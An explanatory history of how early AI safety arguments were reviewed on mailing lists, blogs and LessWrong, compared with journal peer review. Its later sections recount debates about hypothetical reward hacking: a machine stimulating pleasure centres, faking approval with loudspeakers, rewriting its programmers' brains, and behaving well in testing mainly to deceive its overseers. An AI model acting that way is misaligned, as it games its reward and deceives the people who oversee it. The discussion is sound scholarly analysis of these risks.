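# How Mailing Lists, Blogs and Forums Reviewed Early AI Safety Ideas

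## Where AI risk ideas were published and how scholars review work

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Companies, universities and governments now work on it, but from the late 1990s to the late 2010s, people published most of its founding arguments on mailing lists, blogs and web forums, where the main scrutiny came from whoever chose to reply. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) took the subject to an academic journal in *The Singularity*, where he wrote that the discussion had so far taken place largely in internet forums, popular media and books, and workshops run by one independent institute.

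The Singularity Institute was a small nonprofit that took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded it in 2000 to hasten the arrival of advanced AI, but within a few years he shifted its focus to the dangers. Robin Hanson, an economist, has been arguing with Yudkowsky since at least 1998. Hanson's George Mason University profile, *Robin D. Hanson*, also lists nine years as a research programmer. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and published many of the same ideas in academic works.

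### The claims under review

The oldest claim, about speed, dates to 1965, when the statistician I.J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine better than people at all intellectual work could therefore design a better machine than people can, which could then design an even better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers call the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it the "takeoff", and a very fast takeoff in a single place "foom".

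Yudkowsky added arithmetic in a 1996 web essay. He supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The next takes one, because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings. Chalmers records that Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends. Good's argument does not depend on those trends, because machines could get better at design without getting faster, and vice versa.

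Yudkowsky, after changing his mind, and Bostrom both argued that a machine would not necessarily become kinder as it became more intelligent, because intelligence is skill at reaching goals and is compatible with almost any goal. Their usual example is a machine built to make paperclips, which turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. As is common with ideas that began in email, the example's authorship is uncertain. Bostrom made it famous, but at an online reunion of mailing-list veterans in January 2026, both Yudkowsky and the futurist Anders Sandberg thought they might have originated it, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

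If a machine does not develop good goals on its own, people have to supply them, and the remaining claim is that this is very hard. People care about many things and can state only some of them. A powerful machine that pursues an incomplete list will sacrifice whatever the list omits. For example, a machine told only to reduce the number of cancer patients could do so by killing them.

### From the Extropians list to the Alignment Forum

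The Extropians were a circle of technological optimists interested in life extension, nanotechnology and machine minds. Max More (2001), president of the Extropy Institute, wrote in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation* that Perry Metzger started their mailing list in 1991. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* opened with a surviving archive of 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors, covering some eight years, and a hobbyist later added the messages of a successor list. Notable members included Bostrom, Hanson, Yudkowsky, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory came out of the same discussions.

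In September 1998 Hanson tried to organise something like a review on the list. He asked subscribers to examine one set of claims, those of the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the word "singularity" for the change that superhuman intelligence would bring. Subscribers kept discussing their own versions of the singularity instead, and Hanson complained that no single view was getting enough critical analysis for anyone to make progress. He gave up after Vinge himself replied in terms loose enough to fit almost any great change.

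In April 1999, Yudkowsky announced in *LIST: Singularitarians* a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. He approved each subscriber himself. He banned debate on whether such a future was desirable in principle and sent it back to the Extropians. He borrowed a rule for articles from *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints experts' commentaries beside a paper. The rule allowed only one response and one reply from the author. Anyone who wanted to continue had to write a counter-article of equal quality and wait a week to post it. He also reserved a subject tag for messages pointing out errors of logic or fact.

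Yudkowsky's next list, SL4, lasted longer. Its name was short for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had made up for how startling an idea about the future is. Issa Rice, who compiled the *Timeline of the rationality community*, dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000. Subscribers argued over Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's early name for a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for people. The list had moderators. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list, where advanced topics were preferred to going over the basics again.

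Overcoming Bias, the blog that Hanson started on 20 November 2006, had better academic connections. A notice posted that week, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), introduced it as a public forum belonging to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Early contributors included economists and philosophers with no stake in AI, such as Justin Wolfers and Michael Huemer. The blog had a few dozen authors, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, according to its *About* page.

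Yudkowsky left early in 2009 to set up LessWrong. A test version went live on 26 February and general posting opened on 5 March. He started the site with his old posts and brought some users over from SL4, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. Readers could vote on posts and comments. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) recommended the site to another mailing list for its voting, threaded replies and strict standards of clarity. Dai also warned that regulars expected newcomers to know the site's background reading before disagreeing with anyone. Dai described the site as sponsored by Bostrom's institute and effectively "owned" by Yudkowsky, which meant that Yudkowsky controlled the main place for criticising his own ideas.

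According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, activity on the site fell in 2015 and 2016, and a new team under Oliver Habryka took over in 2017. After a trial version in July 2018, that team launched the Alignment Forum on 29 October as a site for technical research with restricted membership. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a smaller site started around 2015. In a statement reproduced on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the founders wrote that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. They now expected more from an online forum, which could do "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

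### How journals and conferences review work

In conventional peer review, experts chosen by an editor assess a work, usually anonymously and before publication. A journal editor rejects many submissions after a quick reading and sends the rest to two or three referees, who report on errors, gaps and importance and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. The author revises and answers the reports point by point, sometimes more than once. The process takes months, and in philosophy it can take more than a year. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where a committee divides up the papers submitted by a deadline, reviewers score them, authors can often write a short rebuttal, and decisions follow within a few months.

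Peer review at a journal does four things. It filters papers, since the journal's readers never see most of the papers it rejects. It corrects mistakes, since the author has to deal with those the referees find before anyone else reads the paper. It certifies the work to people who cannot judge it themselves, such as a hiring committee or a civil servant, who take acceptance as a sign that competent people have checked it. It also directs attention, because scholars follow good journals and referees have to read closely papers they might otherwise have ignored.

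An open forum does little filtering before publication, and outsiders have little reason to treat a high score from its readers as a mark of quality. But it might correct errors better than a journal does, because hundreds of people may read a post on its first day and any of them can object. This kind of open, public criticism of published work is called post-publication review. Its weakness is that nobody has to comment, and the author does not have to answer.

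Few early arguments about AI risk went to journals. An editor who received a paper on Friendly AI in 2002 would have had trouble finding referees, because hardly anyone had published on the subject. Chalmers suspected that the subject's speculative flavour put academics off. Many of the writers, including Yudkowsky, had no university post, so a journal article would not have earned them a job or a promotion, and nobody had trained them to write one. Journals were also slower than mailing lists, where an objection could arrive the same evening.

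There were exceptions. Chalmers names work by Bostrom from 1998 and 2003, by Hanson from 2008, and by the computer scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Hans Moravec, though some of this appeared in books rather than refereed journals. Yudkowsky contributed a chapter to a 2008 Oxford University Press volume co-edited by Bostrom, and gave a conference paper on the complexity of human values in 2011. In 2012 Bostrom set out the claim about intelligence and goals in the journal *Minds and Machines*, calling it the "orthogonality thesis".

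### Four fates of a criticism

A criticism can end in one of four ways, whatever the venue. Suppose someone claims in a forum post that an escaped AI could copy itself onto every computer on Earth within an hour. A reader points out that the files are too large to send that fast, and the author changes "an hour" to "a month". This criticism was *absorbed*, meaning that it changed the claim or the practice. Another reader objects that the computers' owners would notice. The author leaves the post unchanged but explains how criminals run hidden software on other people's machines for years, so this criticism was *answered*.

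Somebody else asks how the AI would run on machines with too little memory. The only reply is a joke, and the author repeats the claim a year later, so the objection is *left standing*. Finally, a moderator deletes a critic's comment about the author's figures and forbids further discussion of them, so the critic is *shut out*.

These terms describe what happened to a criticism, not who was right. An author can absorb a bad objection or give a confident answer that is wrong. Deciding that a reply was inadequate also takes judgement, and people who share the author's assumptions tend to be easier to satisfy.

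### The exchange over Chalmers's article

The fullest academic review of these ideas in the period grew out of the informal discussion. Chalmers had first come across the term "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, and he developed his article from a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference that the Singularity Institute organised. He wanted to restate Good's argument so that opponents would have to specify which step they rejected. In his notation, AI is a machine of at least human level, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

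1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.
4. So there will be AI++, within centuries.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters". Defeaters are events or choices, such as a nuclear war or a deliberate ban, that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others.

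The article came out in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. Awret (2012) recalls in his *Introduction* to the first of two special issues that he and Chalmers agreed that year to collect commentaries on the article, and that there were enough to fill both issues. Unlike ordinary referees, the commentators signed their pieces and wrote after publication. One round of argument, from the talk to the author's response, took about three years.

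In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responded to 26 contributions. The contributors included nine philosophers, eight AI researchers, a physicist, a neuroscientist and a psychiatrist. Only one, Carl Shulman, worked for the Singularity Institute, and he wrote with Bostrom. Chalmers judged that about four pieces wholeheartedly supported the claim that a singularity is likely, about eleven were sympathetic to it, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical.

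Chalmers changed one of his supporting arguments. He had reasoned that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom examined a difficulty with this argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who asks the question must live on such a planet, so we can infer little from our own existence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. They thought evidence from other species could rescue much of the argument. Chalmers still moved it to a secondary role, citing this difficulty and the complexity of evolution, which the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky had raised. He rested his first premise mainly on the prospect of simulating a brain.

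The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that improvements can continue for ever without passing a limit if each is much smaller than the last, as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes 2. Chalmers replied that his definitions already required each step to be at least a fixed size, δ. This answers the formal objection, but his argument then depends on the assumption that steps of that size will keep coming.

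Under this assumption, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, raising a designer's intelligence by δ also raises the intelligence of what it can design by δ. He thought the whole argument might depend on it, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. In his introduction, Awret credits the engineer Igor Aleksander with a worry about diminishing returns, but Chalmers took Aleksander to be making a different point, that building a superhuman mind would require complete knowledge of our own. By Chalmers's count, four of the seven firm sceptics had not really engaged with his arguments.

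The most direct challenge to the thesis came from a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley, who suggested that Good's reasoning should also apply to teaching. An outstanding teacher could train better teachers, who could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. But a teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, so a defender of the intelligence explosion has to explain why designing machines is different. Chalmers thought this was one of the most interesting responses he had come across.

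## Posting, voting and replying on a forum

Chalmers and an editor recruited his critics. Nobody does this for a forum post, so it gets critics only if people see it, and on LessWrong that depends largely on votes.

### From the inbox to the front page

A message to the Extropians list or SL4 went to every subscriber. The software sent messages out in the order they arrived, regardless of quality, and subscribers could not rate them. Someone who thought a message was excellent or worthless could write back, which took effort and added to everyone's email, or stay silent. An author who got no replies could not tell whether readers had agreed, lost interest or deleted the message unopened.

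Readers on LessWrong have to come across a post, and the site's user guide, written in 2019 and updated since, describes how that happens. A moderator looks at every new post and decides whether to put it on the front page. Front-page posts have to relate to the site's main interests, avoid recent news, and try to explain rather than persuade. Other posts stay on the author's personal blog, where most people find them only by changing a setting or looking for them. Moderators also choose about three posts a week to "curate" and email to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 in January 2025.

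The order of posts on the front page depends on their scores and age. LessWrong took its formula from Hacker News, a news site popular with programmers. In the best-known version, a post with *p* points, *t* hours after publication, gets a ranking value of (*p* − 1) / (*t* + 2)^1.8. A day-old post with 101 points gets 100 / 26^1.8, or about 0.28. An hour-old post with 5 points gets 4 / 3^1.8, or about 0.55, so it goes above the older one. If a site chooses a smaller exponent, all posts still sink as they age, but more slowly.

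This is a problem for criticism, because a reader who needs a month to find the flaw in an argument will publish the objection when few people are still looking. LessWrong's developers acknowledged part of the problem in *Take the wheel, Shoggoth* (April 2024), writing that the formula showed people little except recent posts and encouraged them to keep discussing whatever was newest. They started testing automatic recommendations, which later became the default for logged-in users (*Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*).

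Late comments have the same trouble. A user complained beneath the guide that most people read only the top few comments, so early ones keep collecting votes and late ones go unnoticed. The user proposed ranking each comment by (*u* + *a*) / (*v* + *b*), where *u* is its upvotes, *v* is the number of page views since the comment appeared, and *a*/*b* is the usual ratio of upvotes to views. A late comment with 20 upvotes from 100 views would then rank above an early one with 50 upvotes from 1,000. A team member promised to raise the idea with the others.

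### What the votes measure

Votes on a post or comment add up to a running score called karma, and a user's karma is the total for everything they have written. According to the guide, people should upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. Karma therefore measures demand, and a wrong post can get a lot of it by being original, useful or funny.

Every vote on LessWrong originally counted for one point. Since the site's relaunch, a vote's weight has depended on the voter's karma, and *Vote strength* lists the weights. A user with no karma can move a score by one point. At 1,000 karma, a normal vote is worth 2 points and a "strong" vote, cast by holding the button down, is worth 6. A strong vote is worth 10 points at 25,000 karma and reaches its maximum of 16 at 500,000. One member recalled that the weighting was meant partly to stop waves of new users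 from swamping the site's culture. Defenders add that on most of the internet, votes on anything popular come mainly from newcomers. The drawback is that a machine learning professor who joins in order to object has a one-point vote, and an established member's strong vote can cancel ten of those.

Until 2022, LessWrong comments had only one kind of vote, so nobody else could tell whether a reader had upvoted a comment because they had learned from it or because they agreed with it. LessWrong then added a separate vote for agreement. Agreement votes do not affect anyone's karma or the comment's position on the page, so an objection that most readers reject can still stay near the top if they think it is well argued.

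Some users disliked the change. One had valued the lack of a "disagree" button because anyone who disagreed had to work out exactly what the disagreement was and write a comment. This user expected to just click the new button and move on. Another said that large negative numbers beside true statements would make it painful to take part at all. A third had seen a comment's agreement score fall to −10 after one vote.

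The change also came after most of the founding arguments about AI risk. A high score on a post from 2010 shows that readers wanted more like it, but not how many of them thought it was right.

### Revisions and archives

Readers can point out mistakes beneath a post, and the author decides what to do about them. In the comments under LessWrong's own guide, readers reported a few small errors. One said that a link about vote strength led to an outdated file, and a member of the team promised to correct it. Another reported a garbled sentence about Yudkowsky, which now reads properly. A third noticed that the opening sentence was missing the word "for", which still hasn't been added. Nobody disputed these errors, but an author has much less reason to make a correction that would mean giving up an argument.

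Email and forums also leave different records. Nobody can edit an email after sending it, so a list's archive preserves what people wrote at the time. A forum author can rewrite a post, so the comments may include objections to a sentence that is no longer there. But a forum keeps a post and its discussion together, while email discussions scatter. Wei Dai's contributions, for example, ended up on LessWrong and at least four mailing lists. After SL4 went quiet and members discussed closing it, one asked to keep the archive online because people still linked to individual messages. Another offered to copy it to a safer place but had kept only the messages from 2002 onwards.

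### Wei Dai's case against pre-publication review

In 2017 Dai argued on LessWrong that forum discussion was better than peer review before publication. The post grew out of a conversation in which other people had said that peer review saved time, because without it researchers would be overwhelmed by work from cranks and ideas that had already been refuted. Dai replied that both were easy to spot on forums, and two people asked how.

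Dai explained that readers can judge posts in their own specialty directly, and can use votes and comments to decide which other posts are worth reading. Dai saw two advantages over journals. Every specialist can see all the work in the field before anyone has filtered it, so only one of them needs to recognise a promising idea and point it out to the rest. Commenters also write in public, so being careless can damage their reputations in a way that it can't for anonymous referees. Dai thought the system worked "reasonably well" on LessWrong and was troubled that universities were so slow to adopt something similar.

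An unusual idea is much more likely to get through if it needs only one enthusiast rather than the approval of two referees. Suppose twenty specialists read a forum post and each has a 10% chance of recognising its idea as promising. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If a journal needs two referees to approve the same idea, and each has the same 10% chance, it accepts the paper 1% of the time. But bad ideas benefit too. If each specialist has a 5% chance of falling for a particular bad idea, the chance that at least one will promote it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The forum then needs other readers to argue against it. The calculation also assumes that the twenty specialists decide independently.

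Some academics have gone as far as Dai. The philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright argue that journals should abolish review before publication. They looked at how this would change scientists' incentives and behaviour, and concluded that the effects would be good or neutral wherever the evidence allows a confident judgement.

### The replies to Dai

An academic who used LessWrong denied that cranks are easy to deal with. The commenter wrote that sorting them out takes so much effort that academics had given up on it, and added, "I gave up doing this here." Dai partly agreed, accepting that the effort might be too much for someone who also has a university career, but thought it manageable for people who only take part in forums. Dai later edited the reply to suggest that busy academics read only posts that already had many upvotes or praise from people they trusted. This would save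 time but lose much of the first advantage, because those specialists would no longer see all the work unfiltered, and the people filtering it might know less about the subject than they do.

A user near the top of LessWrong's karma rankings wrote that posting an idea and getting no response was very discouraging, and must be worse for people with less standing. Many people do research partly for status, which they get from publications and citations. They could also get it from LessWrong when the site was busy and well-known people were reading it, but that was no longer the case by 2017.

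Dai agreed with almost all of this. Dai said that status was a significant motive, though the user had assumed otherwise, and that Dai's decision theory would probably not exist without feedback and encouragement from several forums. Dai also agreed that links with academia could be one source of status among several. But Dai worried about copying academia's incentives, because it is easy to count papers but hard to tell whether they did any good, and a community that started rewarding publications might be unable to stop.

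The objection about duty came from a commenter who had published one journal article. Two anonymous referees had found important flaws in it. The journal had given them a questionnaire and expected a couple of pages from each, so they had to look for problems. The commenter thought the same people might have ignored the article if it had only been posted on a website. Dai did not reply.

In 2006 the journal *Nature* posted 71 submitted papers online for open comment over four months. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *The problems with calling comments post publication peer review* (2012), 33 of them received no comments, and the comments on the others were few and unhelpful. Scientists had little to gain by commenting on a stranger's paper, though, and *Nature* had no regular community of commenters like LessWrong's. The trial shows that opening a paper to comment is not enough to attract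 comments, but it does not show how often a post on an active forum goes unanswered.

Another commenter in the thread extended Dai's argument, suggesting that if online discussion works better than peer review, a large funder such as Open Philanthropy could set up a mailing list for AI safety academics and award grants based on the discussions. Someone replied that online discussion probably works as well as it does partly because no money depends on it. If grants depended on it, people would start arguing to win them. If that is right, a forum's judgments would become less reliable as more people based decisions on them.

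### How early votes sway later ones

Dai's advice to busy academics also assumes that a high score is a good sign. By contrast, Simply Statistics' *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn’t ready* (2016) had warned that in science generally, popularity and follower counts would determine what people read if there were no journals. Famous journals are also biased towards famous names, but an unknown author can at least get a paper into one.

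A comment's popularity can also make it more popular. *Social influence bias*, a 2013 paper in *Science* by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, showed this on a news site where users rate one another's comments. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to start with one fake upvote, one fake downvote or no fake vote. A comment with a high score may simply be good, so its later upvotes would not show that users were following the crowd. Random assignment made the groups equal in quality on average, so any later difference between them came from the fake votes.

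A fake upvote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it. Comments given a fake upvote ended up with average ratings 25% higher and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. Fake downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but other users corrected them with upvotes, so they had no lasting effect on average.

*Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) examined whether a fake upvote merely attracted more of the people who like to upvote, and found little sign of this. The same kinds of users voted, but a larger share of their votes were positive, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

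It is unclear how large the effect would be on LessWrong. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reported that users in the study followed earlier upvotes on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics or information technology, which are closer to what LessWrong discusses. Many LessWrong users also deliberately vote against the trend. They try to move a comment's total score toward what they think it should be, so they might downvote a decent comment because it already has too many points. A critic objected that karma is supposed to add up people's opinions and becomes pointless if votes do not express them. One of the site's developers replied that, judging from interviews, perhaps 30% to 60% of users think of karma in terms of what the total should be, and disagreed that this defeats the purpose of voting.

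Other features of LessWrong probably make early votes more important than they were in the experiment. Votes determine where a post appears, so they affect both how many people read it and what those readers think. Each new post also starts with its author's own strong upvote, so a newcomer's post begins with 1 point and a post by someone with 25,000 karma begins with 10. In the experiment, the researchers gave each favoured comment only one extra vote. Late readers may not correct the result. One member who tends to read posts months after they appear said that by then the comments usually seem to be in about the right order, so there seems little point in voting.

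Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on LessWrong, so the 25% figure should not be applied to it. But if the twenty specialists in the earlier calculation could all see the score, they would not be judging independently. A well-known author's post starts with an advantage unrelated to its argument, and small differences in karma are weak evidence about which of two posts is better.

### How often posts get a reply

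To explain what is wrong with an argument, a reader has to reply rather than just vote. Nobody appears to have published how many alignment posts receive a substantive reply.

*Researching Alignment Research*, by Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022), collected the field's papers and posts and sorted them by subject. It counted publications and authors, not replies. Its forum announcement, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, reports that work on the foundations of alignment appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum, had few links to more applied research, and came disproportionately from a small number of prolific authors. An author in that area was therefore likely to get replies, if any, from the same few people each time.

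The shortage of data matters because much of the field relies on the forum. About half of the researchers in a 2022 survey called it their main place for sharing work, according to *Unintentional AI safety research*.

Somebody could now make a rough count using the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, a later version of the collection, which contains 14,271 documents and has fields for karma, votes and the number of comments. But it includes only selected LessWrong posts, and if the selection favours good or popular ones, they will have more comments than usual. The number of comments is also a poor guide to their content, since a thank-you or a note about a missing word counts as much as a refutation. Someone would have to read the threads to find out how many posts received real criticism.

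## Objections from AI researchers about what a machine would learn to want

In June 2006, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about whether a machine could learn from examples to want what people want. Hibbard saved the messages on his website, where anyone can still read them. Other AI researchers raised related objections over the following years, and language models have since provided evidence that neither man had at the time.

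### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected controlling intelligent machines with laws, such as the novelist Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Laws are ambiguous, and Hibbard worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then build this ability permanently into more powerful machines, with human happiness as their reward and unhappiness as their punishment. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to do whatever earns it the most reward.

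Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. A machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he suggested taking a mother's love for each of her children as the model.

Hibbard (2003) also criticized the Singularity Institute in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. He argued that corporations and governments would own the most powerful machines and choose their goals, so safety required a public movement and regulation. He added that the Institute's guidelines left programmers to decide what words like "good" and "mistaken" meant. The Institute replied and asked him for a draft regulation, which he wrote. He came away thinking that its supporters had contempt for democracy. The Institute did not take up regulation as its cause.

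### The exchange of June 2006

In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) sent his chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was editing, to the SL4 mailing list and seven other addresses. He said there was still time to fix any gross mistakes. In the chapter on AI, he quoted Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure.

Yudkowsky explained the failure with a story that he later marked as possibly untrue. US Army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photos of forest with tanks and 50 without. It sorted 100 new photos perfectly, but when the Pentagon tried it, it did no better than chance. The researchers had taken all the tank photos on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky suggested that a network trained on smiling people might similarly count a tiny picture of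 a smiley face as a smile. A superintelligence that valued smiles might fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys.

Hibbard replied on 5 June that he had never proposed using the kind of network the army used. He argued that a machine able to take over the galaxy would recognise human expressions better than any person does, so microscopic smileys would not fool it. He also said that his 2004 paper had replaced the 2001 proposal with one in which the machine keeps learning what happiness looks like and is rewarded for that learning when people agree with it.

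The next day Yudkowsky explained why he had singled out Hibbard. The book's editors wanted him to quote particular people, and most of those who held the view had expressed it in conversation or in emails, which nobody expects to meet the standards of a paper. Hibbard had published it in what Yudkowsky called a peer-reviewed AI journal. The piece appeared in *Computer Graphics*, and Hibbard opens it by calling it a column and more or less apologising that it is not about visualisation, the usual subject. It was probably never peer reviewed. Hibbard did not correct the mistake in any of his messages, and Yudkowsky repeated it two years later.

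Yudkowsky argued that the tank story illustrates a general problem with learning from examples. Hibbard could always say that his own algorithm would avoid the problem, but he had not produced one that did. Yudkowsky added that greater intelligence would not help, because "The AI *is* the code" and does not receive it as a set of instructions to check against its makers' intentions. In his account, the machine cannot make microscopic smileys at first, so nobody has a chance to teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, its makers' frowns are too few to matter. He offered Hibbard a footnote linking to a rebuttal and asked the lists for outside opinions on what would be fair.

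On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to say either that reinforcement learning cannot produce intelligence or that it can produce intelligence but not friendliness. The smiley story seemed to need a machine that was brilliant at everything except recognising people. Hibbard withdrew his idea of building in a fixed way of recognising happiness, and asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design. This machine would classify emotions as well as a person could, count death as the worst possible unhappiness, give more weight to the unhappy, and model what makes each individual happy in the long term.

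Another SL4 subscriber, Robin Lee Powell, immediately objected to the stronger design, saying the machine could find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that people do not regard someone in that state as having long-term life satisfaction, so the machine would not either. He asked why it would do something to people that Powell could clearly see they would not want. Powell answered that the machine, unlike Powell, would care only about making people happy and not about what they say they want.

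Yudkowsky made his best argument on 12 June. He said that telling two pictures apart is easy because the information is in the pictures, but nothing in a picture shows whether it belongs with the good examples. Suppose a machine is trained on three smiles, which count as good, and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, which do not. It is later shown a microscopic smiley for the first time. The machine can tell that this is not a human face, but one rule that fits all the training examples groups the smiley with the smiles, and another groups it with the boats. A more intelligent machine would have the same two rules to choose from. Yudkowsky thought the 2004 proposal only moved the problem, since the machine could build tiny loudspeakers that chirped agreement. He then said he needed to move on.

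Hibbard replied on 15 June that people largely agree about how to classify things, which lets them understand one another. He argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do, and that almost everyone agrees a smiley is not a human. He accepted the footnote and Yudkowsky's point that he should have written "classify" rather than "recognize", but said he would be dissatisfied if the smiley example stayed.

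Yudkowsky was right that intelligence alone does not determine which classification a machine will use to guide its actions, but Hibbard was also right that the machine in the story would know the difference between a smiley and a person, and that a reader could easily miss this. The loudspeakers are a better example than the smileys because they do not suggest that the machine is confused. A machine that wants to hear agreement can build loudspeakers while knowing that they are not people.

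### What changed in the chapter

Yudkowsky's draft dated 31 August still contained Hibbard's 2001 paragraph, the tank story and the microscopic smileys, as did the chapter published in 2008. The title had changed from "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk" to "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". A new note linked to both men's arguments, described the 2004 proposal as a replacement for the 2001 one, and mentioned that Hibbard rejected the comparison with the tank network. The August draft also addressed the idea that a machine would surely know what we meant, in nearly the same words as Yudkowsky's email of 6 June. He may have copied the passage from the email into the chapter, or from the chapter into the email.

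Hibbard had asked for three changes, and a footnote was added in response. It partly addressed his complaint about out-of-date ideas, and his main objection was answered. The link led readers to *Reply to AIRisk*, in which Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason".

The exchange compares well with ordinary refereeing in some ways. The critic and the author swapped five long messages in eleven days, and the published chapter directed readers to the critic's side of the argument, which journal articles rarely do. But no editor could make Yudkowsky use a stronger example, and he decided for himself whether his reply was good enough.

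### Counting the possible concepts

Yudkowsky (2008) presented the argument to readers of Overcoming Bias in *Magical Categories* and added a calculation. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" sorts every image into one of two groups, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts.

For example, three black-or-white pixels can form 2^3 = 8 images, and there are 2^8 = 256 concepts, or ways to sort those images into two groups. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining concepts. After five labels, the other three images could still go in either group, so 2^3 = 8 concepts fit the labels. For real photographs, any feasible training set leaves an unimaginably large number of concepts.

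Before it sees any examples, the learner must already prefer some of these concepts to others, a preference called its inductive bias. Yudkowsky said that this bias may not match what the user has in mind. The calculation shows that a mismatch is possible, but it cannot show how often real learning programs go wrong, because they do not choose among the concepts at random. People also learn the word "smile" from a handful of examples.

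Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, replied that rewarding a machine for happy faces was indeed a bad idea. But he thought intelligence requires the ability to form reliable abstractions, so a superintelligence might fill the world with happy faces because that was its goal, but not because it mistook them for happy people. Yudkowsky answered that several good abstractions fit any object. An apple, for example, is a red thing, a product of evolution and something to sell. He also pointed out that Legg's argument counted against Hibbard, who had proposed using smiles as the reward, because a machine rewarded for smiles would go on pursuing them even if it knew they were different from happiness. This answers Legg's objection, and it is stronger than the reply Hibbard got in 2006 because it doesn't require the machine to be confused about anything.

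Other readers improved the story. One called the smileys one of the stupidest examples Yudkowsky could have chosen, and suggested a machine that drugs the water supply to make everyone content. Another noticed a flaw in his account of the machine's early stage, when it supposedly pleases its programmers because that is its only way of getting smiles. Those few smiles would be worth almost nothing compared with what it could make later, so a machine that understood this would behave well mainly to trick the programmers, which is a more worrying reason for good behaviour during testing than the one Yudkowsky gave.

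### Hibbard finds a different error

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, argued with Hibbard again between April and July 2012 in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*. Hibbard maintained that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed that it could learn them but wrote that "capability does not imply motivation". He compared getting the first superintelligence to act on human values to getting the first atomic bomb to explode in the shape of an elephant.

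Hibbard then made a narrower claim. He argued that every reasonable person regards human extinction as the worst possible outcome, so a machine that combined people's values in any sensible way would avoid it. Muehlhauser replied that many people think some fates are worse than death, and that some philosophers would welcome a painless extinction. He added that the machine would need a definition of "human", and that it could prevent extinction by keeping people in zoos or leaving them on the ground attached to drips. Hibbard partly conceded, saying that the question was how narrow the target was, and attributed their remaining disagreement to intuition. Hibbard was more worried about a machine that served a few powerful people. Muehlhauser shared this concern, so the political objection of 2003 was better received, but the two did not agree on what to do about it.

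That September, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that his proposal had been wrong because the machine would get more reward by changing people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited a 2005 book by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter and a 2011 conference paper by Daniel Dewey, and declared the smiley argument moot.

Powell had made almost the same objection on SL4 six years earlier, within a day or so of reading the stronger design. Yudkowsky's August 2006 draft also described a machine that rewrites its programmers' brains so that they are satisfied with its code. Hibbard at first answered Powell's criticism, and accepted it only in 2012, after meeting the problem in formal work. It may have helped that Hutter and Dewey wrote about reinforcement learning in mathematical terms that Hibbard used himself, and that neither was attacking him.

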